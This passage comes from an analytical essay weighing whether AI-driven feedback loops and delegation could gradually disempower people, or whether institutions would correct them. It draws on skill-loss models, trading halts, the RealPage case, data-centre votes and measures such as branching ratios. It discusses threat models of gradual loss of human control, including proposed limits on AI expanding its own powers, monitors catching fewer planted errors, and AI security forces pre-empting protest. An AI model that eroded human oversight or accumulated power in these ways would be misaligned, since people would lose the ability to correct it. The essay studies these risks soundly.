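The first term on the right-hand side is learning. People learn at a rate a, but only from the share of the work they still do themselves, 1 − D. The factor H + e makes learning faster for people who already know something, and 1 − H slows it as they approach mastery. The constant e, set at 0.01, represents what someone with no skill can gain from education and training. The second term is forgetting, at a rate b. People forget faster when they delegate more and when they have more skill to lose.

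At the baseline values (a = 0.05, b = 0.03), people with a skill of 0.8 who delegate a tenth of their work keep improving, because learning adds about 0.007 to their skill in each time step and forgetting takes away about 0.002. If they delegate half, learning adds only 0.004 and forgetting takes away 0.012. Their skill starts to decline when they delegate more than about a quarter.

A second equation describes how delegation changes. People hand over more work when AI is better at it than they are and when others around them are doing the same. People who delegate lose skill, which widens AI's lead and gives them more reason to delegate.

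Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people for 200 steps, varying the AI's capability, K, where 1 means as good as a human expert. When K was below 0.80, average skill ended above 0.80. At a K of 0.85 it ended at 0.59, and at 0.90 it ended at 0.16. If this is right, one improvement in AI could do little damage and the next, though no larger, could do a great deal, which would make it risky to wait for warning signs.

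But even when the level at which skill settles changes sharply, people lose the skill gradually. At the forgetting rates Park and colleagues derive from the studies, the colonoscopy doctors would lose half their skill in about eight months, and the pilots in about 29 years. A hospital that tested its doctors once a year might miss most of the decline, while an airline would have decades to respond.

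There are also good reasons to doubt the threshold of 0.85. It appears in the simulation because random variation pushes some people past the point where the loop takes over. In the equations alone, a society that starts with full skill and no delegation stays there until K reaches 1. The threshold also ranges from about 0.82 to 0.92 depending on the assumptions.

K is hard to measure too. Park and colleagues estimate it by comparing how AI systems and human experts score on tests of general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. By this measure GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023, already well past the threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that such scores can mislead because a bar exam, for example, mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models recall well, and reveals much less about a lawyer's practical work. Park and colleagues describe the threshold as a hypothesis derived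 from the model, not an established fact.

The forgetting rates rest on thin evidence.

| Group | Loss of skill in the model | Period | Forgetting rate | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students using GPT-4 | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 a session | Compares them with other students, so it measures learning, not forgetting |
| Colonoscopy doctors | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.020 a week | Other things may have changed at the same time |
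| Drivers using satnavs | 30% | 36 months | 0.010 a month | Derived from a correlation between satnav use and declining spatial memory |
| Airline pilots | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 a month | Treats the share of pilots who failed as the average loss of skill |

Each row has one measurement and one adjustable rate, so the model would have fitted any result. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and offer a larger test based on PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds. They used internet access as a stand-in for delegation and fitted the model to 102 mathematics results from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model fitted well with only three adjustable numbers, and scores fell more steeply in countries with more internet access.

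This test has serious problems. Each PISA round examines a new group of teenagers, so falling scores cannot show that people forgot what they once knew. Populations and school curriculums also changed while internet access was rising. The average score across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell 28 points over the whole period, but 17 of those points were lost after 2018, a period that includes the pandemic's school closures. Park and colleagues point out that scores were already falling before then, but accept that the data cannot prove what caused the decline.

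### Would lost skill be gone for good?

Park and colleagues' own equation does not support their claim that a society that delegated to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without it to recover.

If people stop delegating completely, D is 0 and the forgetting half of the equation disappears. The time they need to get from no skill to a skill of one half is then

time = [ln((0.5 + e) ÷ 0.5) − ln(e)] ÷ [a(1 + e)]

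where ln is the natural logarithm. With e at 0.01, this is about 4.6/a. At the baseline value of a, it comes to about 92 time steps. Park and colleagues give a figure of about 2,000, apparently because they extended the very slow pace at the start of recovery and did not allow for learning to speed up as skill returns.

The school data give a much lower learning rate, 0.013. Park and colleagues do not state the unit, but the data run over years. If the rate is per year, recovery to one half would take about 350 years, which would suggest lock-in. But the equation treats a society that has lost a skill like a child who never had it, since both start at zero. By the same arithmetic, a pupil who did every exercise unaided would need 350 years to get halfway to mastery, and would leave school after 12 years with a skill of less than 0.002, far below what pupils actually achieve.

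The other half of the claim also fails. The same data give a forgetting rate of 0.004. If this rate is also per year, ten years of total delegation would remove only about 4 per cent of people's skill, so there would be little to recover.

Recovery is also still possible when a society has almost nothing left to build on. It takes about 2.3/a if e is 0.1, 4.6/a if e is 0.01 and 6.9/a if e is 0.001, so each tenfold cut in what the society has left adds about 2.3/a to the recovery time.

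The main obstacle to recovery is keeping D at 0. In the delegation equation, people hand work back to AI whenever it is better than they are, and someone relearning a skill may be worse than AI for years. To recover, people would have to keep doing the work themselves even though AI would do it better, possibly while their rivals use AI. In this model, lock-in comes more from people's unwillingness to do without AI than from forgetting.

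### Other ways to get stuck

Organisations can lose abilities that their members still have. Park and colleagues suggest an e of 0.25 for individuals but only 0.01 for institutions. For the individual figure, they cite research on people who remembered some of their school Spanish for up to 50 years. An airline that closed its flight school would lose the simulators, the examiners and the routine by which each generation trained the next. Rebuilding those could take years, even if every retired pilot remembered how to fly. Park and colleagues therefore recommend protecting training programmes, written records and apprenticeships.

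A service can also become hard to replace because everyone has arranged their work around it. In Shu and Wei's model, work goes to the system with the highest sum of value and fit. Value is quality divided by cost, and fit grows with past use. Suppose a hospital's current system scores 1.0 for value and has built up 0.4 for fit, because staff, suppliers and insurers are used to it. A safer rival that scores 1.2 for value and 0 for fit loses 1.2 to 1.4, and falls further behind each year that the hospital keeps the old system.

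Shu and Wei propose three limits to keep people in charge. AI should not be able to make decisions that would be very hard to reverse, directly control critical resources such as weapons or energy systems, or expand its own powers without outside approval. In their model, these limits guarantee that people keep the final say. They would be useful against a sudden loss of control, but much less so against gradual dependence. Dependence can grow through decisions that are each easy to reverse and break none of the limits, such as letting agents approve one more type of invoice.

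Finally, the people who could reverse a change may not want to. Bales suggests that elites might benefit from a world run by AI and so have little reason to intervene. Owners can spend some of a system's profits on lobbying or lawsuits to defend it, and the longer it runs, the more they have to spend. Detecting the harm early is then not enough. If German petrol stations earn more because of their pricing software, their owners have no reason to switch it off, even if every driver knows that it raises prices.

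## Can human institutions correct the course?

The second main objection to the catastrophe argument is that harmful loops will start and some will grow, but people would organise against them and make institutions act. Petrol stations, for example, won't give up profitable software just because drivers dislike it, but drivers can also vote, sue and complain to regulators.

### What the gradual scenarios leave out

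Jedlička aims this criticism particularly at Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms and Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment. Both treat society as a set of connected systems, which Jedlička argues leaves little room for conflict or collective action. They project today's trends forward with attitudes unchanged, as if people would watch their influence shrink for decades without changing their minds about the cause.

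People respond to what they believe a technology is doing, so resistance can begin before the harm is large. If a company cuts jobs, the political reaction depends more on whether the public blames AI than on whether AI was the reason. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for an extreme case in which the mere expectation of very powerful AI disrupts society enough to change how AI develops. A forecast of disempowerment could then turn out wrong because it frightened people into preventing it.

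Workers have organised against new technology before. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike and won limits on the use of AI. Jedlička notes that many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. But people whose jobs depend on AI would defend it.

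Jedlička also expects the United States, the European Union and China to take different paths because their laws and institutions differ. That matters because a permanent loss of human influence would have to happen everywhere. If each of the three regions had an independent 50 per cent chance of it, the chance of it happening in all three would be only 12.5 per cent. But if a cautious region lost its industry to the others, the chances would not be independent, and the combined chance could be much closer to 50 per cent.

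History offers better evidence that people resist than that their resistance works. The Luddites had little lasting effect on the use of machines. Jedlička concedes that the outcome of such conflicts is indeterminate, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. Jedlička also warns against survivorship bias, since societies have escaped many technological traps so far but have never had to deal with machines cleverer than people.

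The charge that these accounts contain only positive feedback is a little overstated. Kulveit and colleagues discuss voting, strikes and protest, but they argue that AI would weaken all of them. Suppose AI's share of important decisions would grow by 20 per cent a year without resistance, and that resistance removes a quarter of the result. Each year the share is multiplied by 1.2 × 0.75, or 0.9, so it shrinks. If AI weakens the resistance until it removes only 15 per cent, the share is multiplied by 1.2 × 0.85, or 1.02, and it grows. Jedlička is right that a scenario without resistance is incomplete, but whether resistance changes the outcome depends on how strong it is and how well it lasts. The best available guide to that is how institutions have performed before.

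### Trading halts and thirty years of repairs

American stock exchanges have been developing ways to halt a fast-moving market since the 1980s. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchanges and industry advisers produced at the SEC's request, traces how the rules for stopping the whole market changed after each failure.

| Event | Problem | Repair | Time taken |
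|---|---|---|---|
| October 1987: the Dow Jones index falls 22.6% in a day | Exchanges had no agreed way to stop trading | First market-wide halts | 12 months |
| October 1997: two halts end trading early after a 7.2% fall | Thresholds were too low and too close together | New thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30% | 6 months |
| May 2010: the Flash Crash | A fall of about 9% triggered no halt | New thresholds of 7%, 13% and 20% | 2 years |
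| March 2020: four halts | Shares and futures had different overnight and reopening rules | Futures limits now match, and futures reopen five minutes before shares | 7 months |

Under current rules, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 stops trading in all shares for 15 minutes. A 13 per cent fall stops it again, and a 20 per cent fall closes the market for the day.

After 2010, regulators also banned the placeholder quotes at which some shares had traded for a penny, and ordered a single record of trading across all exchanges. They set a price band for each share around its recent average. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for at least five minutes.

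These single-share pauses had a difficult test on 24 August 2015, when prices plunged at the opening. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* says the SEC counted 1,278 pauses, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products. These are mostly funds that hold a basket of investments and trade like a share. Other safeguards had delayed the opening of nearly half the shares in those baskets on the New York Stock Exchange, which made the funds hard to value. The delays cannot be the whole explanation, because a fund that tracks Nasdaq shares also swung wildly even though all those shares had opened on time.

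The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) compared three funds that track the S&P 500 and so hold almost identical shares. In two of them, the gap between the best buying and selling prices grew to about six times its usual size. Trading in the third fund was paused twice, and between the pauses its gap exceeded 250 times the usual size. The pauses may have cut that fund off from the trades that normally keep its price in line, but the analysis was exploratory, and the fund may have been in trouble before the pauses. If the pauses were to blame, the failure came from safeguards interacting, much as Perrow would have predicted.

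The market-wide halts did better. They had not been triggered since 1997, and then the pandemic triggered them four times in ten days in March 2020. On 16 March the S&P 500 had fallen far enough to trigger a halt one second after the market opened. Each time, trading stopped in all of the more than 9,000 listed shares and funds, and every S&P 500 company was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. Staff at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange still had to stop futures trading by hand after hearing about the halt on a conference call. This took about a minute, and about 4,400 contracts traded during that delay across the four halts.

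The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Its members run the halts or trade under them, and they could not observe how those days would have gone without a halt. Prices fell further after each of the four halts, and the S&P 500 ended 16 March down 12 per cent. Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* reports that over 28 per cent of shares on the two main exchanges had at least one single-share pause in March, compared with 1.4 per cent in January.

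Each trading halt in March 2020 gave people 15 minutes, but the recovery also needed other institutions, including the Federal Reserve, which cut interest rates almost to zero and set up emergency lending. And a pandemic caused the fall. March 2020 is good evidence that trading halts work, but weaker evidence that they would stop a runaway loop between programs.

### Do the brakes cause trouble of their own?

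Traders who expect a halt might trigger it by rushing to sell before it begins, which economists call the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which prices swing much more as the market nears the threshold, making a halt more likely, and finds support for it in market data. In the model, circuit breakers affect prices even when no halt occurs, and according to MIT Sloan they generally lower them.

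Other researchers looked for a magnet effect and did not find it. Research by the World Federation of Exchanges, an industry trade body, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts of March 2020. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) found that trading slowed as prices approached the threshold.

Evidence on what happens after a pause is also mixed. Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How effective are trading pauses?*, studied the American pauses introduced after the Flash Crash. They found that prices took in new information better during a pause, but that afterwards prices were more volatile and trading was harder. Kasahara and Yamada, in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, found that pauses in Tokyo reduced later volatility and narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices. Because shares in trouble are the ones that get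 paused, it is hard to separate the effects of the pause from those of the trouble. Their method deals with this by using the fact that Tokyo sets its triggers in yen. Shares at different price levels therefore need different percentage moves to set off a pause, for reasons unrelated to how troubled they are. In Europe, Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues (2020), in *Market impacts of circuit breakers*, found that prices were calmer after a halt but the gap between buying and selling prices was wider.

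The clearest failure was in China. In January 2016 its exchanges introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5 per cent fall and closed for the day after a 7 per cent fall. The market hit both thresholds on 4 January and again on 7 January, and regulators then suspended the scheme. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts added to volatility instead of steadying the market. American exchanges had learned in 1997 that low thresholds set close together work badly. Institutions do not automatically learn from one another, which is a problem for an objection that relies on societies learning from their mistakes.

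### A remedy that took two decades

Institutions have been slower to respond to pricing software. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. It bought one of its main products, YieldStar, in 2002. The US Department of Justice later alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private information about their rents and empty flats, and that the software used it to help them all charge more.

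Few tenants could have known about this before the news organisation ProPublica investigated it in October 2022. Tenants began suing within days, and the Department of Justice and eight states sued in August 2024. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage, which admitted no wrongdoing, would stop using rivals' current private data to recommend rents, train its models only on data at least a year old, and accept an outside monitor.

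State legislatures acted at about the same time. New York passed a law in October 2025 against setting rents with software that coordinates landlords, and RealPage challenged it in court before it took effect. A California law that took effect in January 2026 covers every industry. It prohibits firms from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing another firm into following the algorithm's recommended price.

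The remedy came some 23 years after RealPage bought YieldStar, though this overstates the delay because the software had far fewer users at first. Most of that time passed before the problem was detected. Once the public knew, the settlement and the first state laws took about three years, not much longer than the two years exchanges needed to agree on new trading halts after the Flash Crash.

These remedies may not work in the cases that most concern interaction researchers. RealPage was a single company serving many landlords, so prosecutors could sue it and demand its records. The programs that Calvano and colleagues studied kept prices high without a shared supplier, private data or messages to each other. American competition law generally requires an agreement between firms, and two programs that separately learn to match each other's prices may never make one.

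### How institutions responded to AI in 2026

In November 2026, American voters resisted part of the AI industry directly by siding against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) reports CNBC's count of 41 measures in ten states. According to Capital B, a news site, the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

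This supports Jedlička's claim that people mobilise well before a catastrophe. But opponents mainly objected to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution, and a data centre that one town rejects may be built elsewhere. The votes are evidence that residents can stop a building they can see, but not that voters would act on a loss of influence that leaves their bills unchanged.

The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, believe AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For 2027 they limited each author to five submissions, made submissions public, and required a video in which an author explains the work. They responded quickly, and they had both control over the submission rules and a view of how many papers were arriving. Even so, the public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, about twice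 as many as at earlier editions. The limit may have prevented a larger increase, but it did not bring reviewers' workload back to its earlier level.

Two AI companies have agreed to let in outside assessors. Anthropic announced in October that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other assessors, who can publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Anthropic compared its assessors to the examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners have a regulator's legal powers, while these assessors have access only because the companies agreed to it. The assessors should make problems easier to detect, but someone still has to act on their reports.

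International institutions have moved much more slowly. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that governments agreed in November, after 13 years of discussion, to start drafting rules on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Experts have two more years to produce a text. Governments have not decided whether it will be binding, and even a binding text would apply only to countries that agree to it. Institutions like the U.N. would have to end a race between states such as the one in Critch's Flash War.

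### When correction works

Some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems for years with very few serious accidents. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, studied several of these "high-reliability organisations", including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. On a carrier's flight deck, even the most junior sailor can stop operations if they see a danger, without asking a superior. Crews practise constantly, partly because so many sailors are new. In *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe added that such organisations treat small errors as warnings and let whoever knows most about a problem decide, whatever their rank.

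The political scientist Scott Sagan was more sceptical. *The Limits of Safety* (1993) examined close calls with American nuclear weapons and found that the military had often failed to learn from them, partly because people had reasons to hide mistakes. An organisation's clean record may therefore be due to luck rather than reliability.

This research and the cases above suggest that correction works best when the harm is obvious, a person or body is clearly responsible for dealing with it and can halt the system, and everyone involved has practised responding.

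| Case | Is the harm plain? | Who owns the problem? | Who can halt it? | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market crashes | Yes, within minutes | The exchanges | The exchanges, automatically | Tests four times a year |
| Rent-setting software | Not for many years | RealPage and its landlords | Courts and legislatures | Little |
| Local data centres | Yes, to residents | The developer | Local voters and councils | Regular elections |
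| Conference submissions | Yes, to reviewers | The organisers | The organisers | First attempt |
| Risky AI models | Partly | The company that built them | Mainly the company | Just beginning |
| Autonomous weapons | Disputed | Many governments | Each government, for its own weapons only | None |

Rehearsals are easy to undervalue because a successful one looks uneventful. In 2019 the exchanges prepared to rehearse how they would reopen the morning after a 20 per cent fall had closed the market. While preparing, they found that they planned to reopen in different ways, a fault nobody could have found by examining one exchange. They agreed on a common procedure in March 2020, the month of the four halts, and tested it in September, though the market never fell far enough to need it.

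The objection is convincing for failures that resemble a market crash, which are sudden, visible and confined to a system with an operator. It is much less convincing for a gradual loss of influence, which might never produce a day when the harm is obvious. Nobody owns the economy or has the authority to pause it. Institutions can still rehearse some parts of a recovery. The water company described earlier could run its works by hand for a week each year, which would maintain its operators' skills and show managers how long a return to manual control would take.

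### Can one institution repair another?

Democracies spread power so that one part of society can correct failures in another. Governments regulate companies, voters replace governments, and journalists and campaigners change what voters want. Kulveit and colleagues reply that harmful influence can spread through the same connections. Tobacco companies, for instance, spent decades using their profits to shape both laws and public attitudes. Many governments did eventually correct this by restricting smoking, but only long after doctors had shown that it caused cancer.

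Even a successful repair can leave people more exposed. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, and their main example is a government that shares out the income from AI. Suppose a government raises £100 billion a year, £70 billion of it from taxes on wages. AI then replaces most workers, so the government raises the £100 billion from AI companies instead and pays £60 billion of it to households. Nobody goes hungry, so the economic problem looks solved.

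The political relationship, however, has reversed. Before the change, a general strike would have threatened most of the government's revenue. Afterwards, a strike costs the government almost nothing, and the government can threaten to stop the payments. The earlier calculation, in which transfers protected people's share of wealth, assumed that the government would keep making them. This reversal is a reason to doubt that it would.

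Kulveit and colleagues find the same difficulty in protecting people from manipulative AI content. A state that does this gains the power to decide what people may read. Giving voters more control over the state would guard against abuse of that power, but would also make the state more vulnerable to whoever can manipulate voters.

Votes can protect people who have little economic leverage. Many pensioners depend on the state for much of their income and have no work to withdraw, yet governments hesitate to cut pensions because older people vote in large numbers. But pensioners live in states that still need other people's work. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a state that doesn't, and whose AI security force could predict a protest and stop it before it began. No such state has existed, so the example of pensioners cannot show how one would treat its citizens.

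A bureaucracy without humans may also be harder to build than it seems. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* argues that even artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work, does not promise one. If officials remain, they can still refuse orders. AI might also strengthen citizens as well as governments. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes a future in which anyone can have an AI agent check a politician's claims against the evidence and the politician's earlier statements. This would make problems easier to notice, but it would not restore the power to strike. Page also describes a darker future that resembles Orwell's *1984*.

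### Short-sighted governments and weakened local politics

Governments may also fail to correct a slow problem because urgent ones keep arriving. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how this failure could reinforce itself. AI systems that select news to attract attention make visible crises seem more urgent than slow, structural risks. Each crisis uses up money and pulls expert staff away from prevention, until the institution can no longer do preventive work. It then relies more on AI, which by then is applying values that people set years earlier and can no longer easily revise.

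In Sahoo's simulation of this process, people's capacity to govern fell past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years without countermeasures. With measures such as a formal way to challenge AI decisions and a guaranteed minimum of attention for high-impact problems, this took 25 to 35 years but still happened. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about institutions, including that a point of no return exists, so they are not a forecast. Although Sahoo treats the delay as failure, an extra decade could be decisive, and would have given the water company's managers ample time to respond.

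The proposed remedy is to keep some capacity from being diverted to immediate crises. Sahoo suggests prevention budgets that only a large majority could change, and requiring people to deliberate over some decisions themselves even if AI could decide faster. Many countries already shield their central banks from day-to-day politics, and American exchanges keep testing trading halts that they hardly ever use. These examples count against the claim that institutions inevitably neglect prevention, though both protect financial markets, whose failures are expensive and obvious.

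In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Roger Myerson (2026) worries that AI could leave fewer people in a position to object. He divides workers into "networkers", who could do their jobs from home during the pandemic, and "caretakers", who had to be physically present. Motors replaced muscle, while the telegraph and its successors made human judgement more useful over long distances. By the twentieth century, these changes had produced a large, literate middle class that processed information for big organisations, which may have helped democracy to spread. Because AI can do the networkers' work, large organisations could grow larger while fewer people ran them. Myerson fears that this concentration of power would undermine political institutions unless countries reinforce their local foundations. *The Political-Economic Risks of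 AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores a similar risk, which it considers unlikely but extreme, that AI could concentrate the world economy and break democratic institutions.

Myerson's distinction also implies that caretakers would keep their leverage for as long as machines could not do physical work, and a strike by nurses or electricians can be more disruptive than one by office staff. The data-centre votes fit the emphasis on local institutions, since residents won where a town or county could decide for itself. But a county can refuse a building permit and still have no say over the software that sets its rents, screens its job applicants or advises its government. The people affected by that software have no ballot measure to vote on, and the institutions that could act for them may be relying on the same software.

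## What evidence would tell the two sides apart?

Both sides can explain most of what has happened so far, so the useful evidence is whatever would surprise one of them. The catastrophe side thinks all five steps could well hold, while the corrective side thinks people and institutions would stop the sequence before the last step.

| Step | The catastrophe view predicts | The corrective view predicts | What could separate them within a few years | Fits both, so decides nothing |
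|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Systems jointly produce an outcome nobody chose | Such failures spread to new fields as agents multiply | They appear, then become rarer as firms and regulators learn | Incidents per million dealings between agents with different owners | One more flash crash or pricing scandal |
| 2. Some interactions amplify themselves | Agents set off more of one another's actions, and cascades cross between industries | Limits on spending, requests and links keep cascades small | The branching ratio, using the same method every year | A violent cascade that ends within hours |
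| 3. Oversight weakens | Reviewers and monitors catch a falling share of planted errors | The share holds steady or rises as monitors improve | Planted-error tests that cover several agents at once | People approving fewer actions one by one |
| 4. The change becomes hard to reverse | Each trial without AI is slower and costlier than the last | Costs level off, and some organisations go back | Regular reversal drills | Wider use of AI |
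| 5. The result is catastrophic | People lose influence in many countries at once, even where they object | Countries diverge, and some win influence back | Whether votes, strikes and court rulings still change what AI-run organisations do | A falling labour share, or another year without a catastrophe |

The Flash Crash belongs in the last column. One side cites the fall and the other cites the recovery, and both are right.

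Jedlička observes that the gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress, so an interruption would help test them. If public objections to losing a say led a country to stop using AI for work it was doing well, that would count somewhat against the catastrophe view. The votes against data centres don't quite qualify, because they stopped new buildings but didn't remove AI from any work it was already doing.

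### How much one observation should count

Suppose someone gives the catastrophe view a 20 per cent chance, which is odds of 1 to 4. They then learn that reversal drills are getting slower in most organisations that hold them, and suppose this is three times as likely if the view is right as if it is wrong. Multiplying the odds by three gives 3 to 4, so their new estimate is 3/7, or about 43 per cent. The 20 per cent and the factor of three are illustrative, and nobody has measured either.

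A test that can raise the estimate must also be able to lower it. Suppose the chance that drills slow is 60 per cent if the catastrophe view is right and 20 per cent if the corrective view is right, which could explain the factor of three. The chance that they don't slow is then 40 per cent on the first view and 80 per cent on the second, so finding that they don't would halve the odds and lower the estimate from 20 per cent to 11.

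Striking news can be very weak evidence by this standard. If a fall in labour's share of income had a 60 per cent chance of happening under one view and a 50 per cent chance under the other, seeing it would raise the estimated probability of the first view only from 20 to 23 per cent.

It is also easy to count the same evidence several times. A boom in AI investment could push up companies' spending on AI, their electricity use and the share of income going to their owners. Someone who treated these as three independent observations, each tripling the odds, would raise their probability from 20 to 87 per cent because of a single boom.

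### Human economic weight

Labour's share of income is the most familiar measure of how much an economy depends on people. One version divides employees' pay and benefits by gross domestic income, the total income from a country's production. This share was about half in the United States in 2026.

The catastrophe view predicts that this share will fall, but the figure is a poor test of that prediction. Kulveit and colleagues cite an American labour share of about 60 per cent, stable for over a century. The two numbers differ by about ten points, but most of that gap comes from definitions rather than a fall in the share, because the 60 per cent figure also counts part of what self-employed people earn.

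Labour's share of income was falling well before companies used language models. Economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions and the growth of very profitable firms that employ few people. Heavy investment can also lower the share, because gross income includes the money that covers wear and tear on equipment. If wages are 50 out of a total income of 100, and wear and tear on new computer chips raises the total to 102, labour's share falls from 50 to about 49 per cent even though wages haven't changed.

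If AI causes labour's share to fall, the fall should be steepest in the industries and occupations that adopted AI earliest, and it should start after they adopted it. Consumer spending, which Kulveit and colleagues put at around 70 per cent of American output, is a useful second check. If it held up while labour's share fell, people would still be steering what the economy makes, though the total doesn't show whether a few rich households had most of that influence.

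Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to record AI's share of output separately from both labour and capital. This is hard because what firms pay for AI may not reflect how much work it does. An accountancy firm might bill £10 million a year, pay £200,000 for AI, and have AI do half the work. AI's share would be 2 per cent by payment and 50 per cent by work done. If the price of AI then halved, its share by payment would drop to 1 per cent, although the firm would depend on it as much as before. A measure based on payments could therefore fall even as AI took over more of the work, which is the change it is meant to detect.

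They also propose tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. Spending is probably easier to track, because payments leave records. Decisions are harder to classify, because a director who signs whatever the software recommends is still formally the decision-maker. Counting how often people change a recommendation, and how often those changes stand, would reveal more.

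Kulveit and colleagues also list cultural and political measures, including the share of widely consumed content created mainly by people, AI's part in lobbying and policymaking, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand the law. Legislative complexity would need a long baseline, since tax codes were hard to understand long before AI. Every measure on the list depends on how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence, which Kulveit and colleagues leave open.

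An index that combines such measures is still at the planning stage, as far as the public record shows. In an August 2025 interview with Wilbin, Kulveit's co-author David Duvenaud discussed emerging projects, including a "Gradual Disempowerment Index". No values seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

Anyone building such an index will have to choose weights, and the choice could decide the result. Suppose human influence scores 40 out of 100 in the economy, 70 in culture and 80 in the state. With equal weights, the average is 63, which looks fairly comfortable. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that weakness in one system spreads to the others. If so, the economy's score of 40 matters most.

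### Does trading feed on itself?

The natural measure for step 2 is the branching ratio, the average number of further events that one event directly triggers. Researchers who have estimated it for the E-mini, the contract at the centre of the Flash Crash, agree on the formula but disagree on most other points.

Filimonov and Sornette fitted a model in which each price change temporarily raises the chance of another. They found that the ratio, meaning the average number of further changes each one directly triggers, rose from about 0.3 in 1998 to above 0.7 from 2007 onwards. At 0.3, a piece of outside news leads to about 1.4 price changes in total, and at 0.7 to about 3.3. Automated trading spread over the same years, so this looks like good evidence that automation was bringing the market closer to the threshold of 1.

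*Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud, 2013) studied the same contract from 1998 to 2011 and found a ratio close to 1 throughout. By this account, automation had not raised the ratio, which was already high in 1998.

The results differ mainly because of how long each model lets one price change influence later ones. Filimonov and Sornette used a model in which the influence fades quickly, and fitted it to short stretches of trading. Hardiman and colleagues let it fade slowly, over as long as several days. When the influence lasts longer, more price changes can count as effects of earlier ones, and fewer as responses to news. Filimonov and Sornette later replied that a market that alternates between busy and quiet periods can produce an estimated ratio near 1 even when the true ratio is lower.

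A shortcut that Hardiman and Bouchaud published in 2014 makes the problem easy to see. It needs only the number of price changes in each of many long periods of equal length:

branching ratio ≈ 1 − √(mean ÷ variance)

If the periods average 100 price changes with a variance of 100, the ratio is 0, because unconnected events would vary that much. If the variance is 10,000, the ratio is 0.9. But the ratio can be high even when no price change triggers another. If half the periods are quiet and average 50 changes, while the other half are full of news and average 150, the overall mean is 100 and the variance is about 2,600, so the formula gives 0.8. An economist would report that four-fifths of price changes were reactions to other price changes, when none were.

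Neither series extends beyond 2011, so neither covers a market with AI agents. Garcia Seuma's estimate for the 2025 crypto cascade is more recent, but it covers one exchange on one day.

If Hardiman and colleagues are right, the American futures market has operated near the threshold for decades, with many scares but no runaway disaster. That would count against treating a high ratio alone as an alarm. A rise over time, measured with the same method, would be more informative than any single reading. Companies that run AI agents could avoid most of the statistical argument by logging which message led to which action and counting how many actions each message set off.

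### Slower recovery as a warning

Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tip into a different state, because the forces that pull them back to normal weaken. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer and colleagues, 2009) reviews this idea.

A simple version of the mathematics is

next deviation = φ × present deviation + new shock

where the deviation is the distance from normal, and φ is the fraction of it that remains after one period. If φ is 0.5 and a period is a month, nine-tenths of a disturbance has gone in a little over three months. If φ is 0.9, that takes about 22 months. Because old shocks linger and pile up, the system's ordinary swings also become about twice as large, even though the shocks themselves are no bigger. An analyst can look for either sign, by timing recoveries or by checking whether each month's figure has become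 more similar to the last.

Carpenter and colleagues saw the warning signs in a real ecosystem when they gradually added predatory fish to a Wisconsin lake and compared it with an untouched lake nearby. The signs appeared more than a year before the food web finished changing.

Before past crashes, however, major stock indices did not generally become slower to recover from shocks, though prices did become more variable (Guttal et al., 2016). Rising variability is a weak signal, because larger shocks from outside the market would also produce it.

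False alarms would be a serious problem for anyone monitoring a whole society. Suppose a government tracks 200 indicators, of which four are approaching a tipping point. If its test catches three of the four and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest, it will raise about 13 alarms, about ten of them false. Ministers who had investigated the first few might ignore the rest.

A missed warning is the more worrying error here. AI could speed up recovery from small faults while making a large failure harder to survive. Agents at a water company might repair minor breakdowns in minutes, improving recovery times, while the number of people who could run the works without them kept falling. Because the agents would be working during these breakdowns, the company's dangerous dependence on them would show only when they were unavailable.

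### Trials without AI

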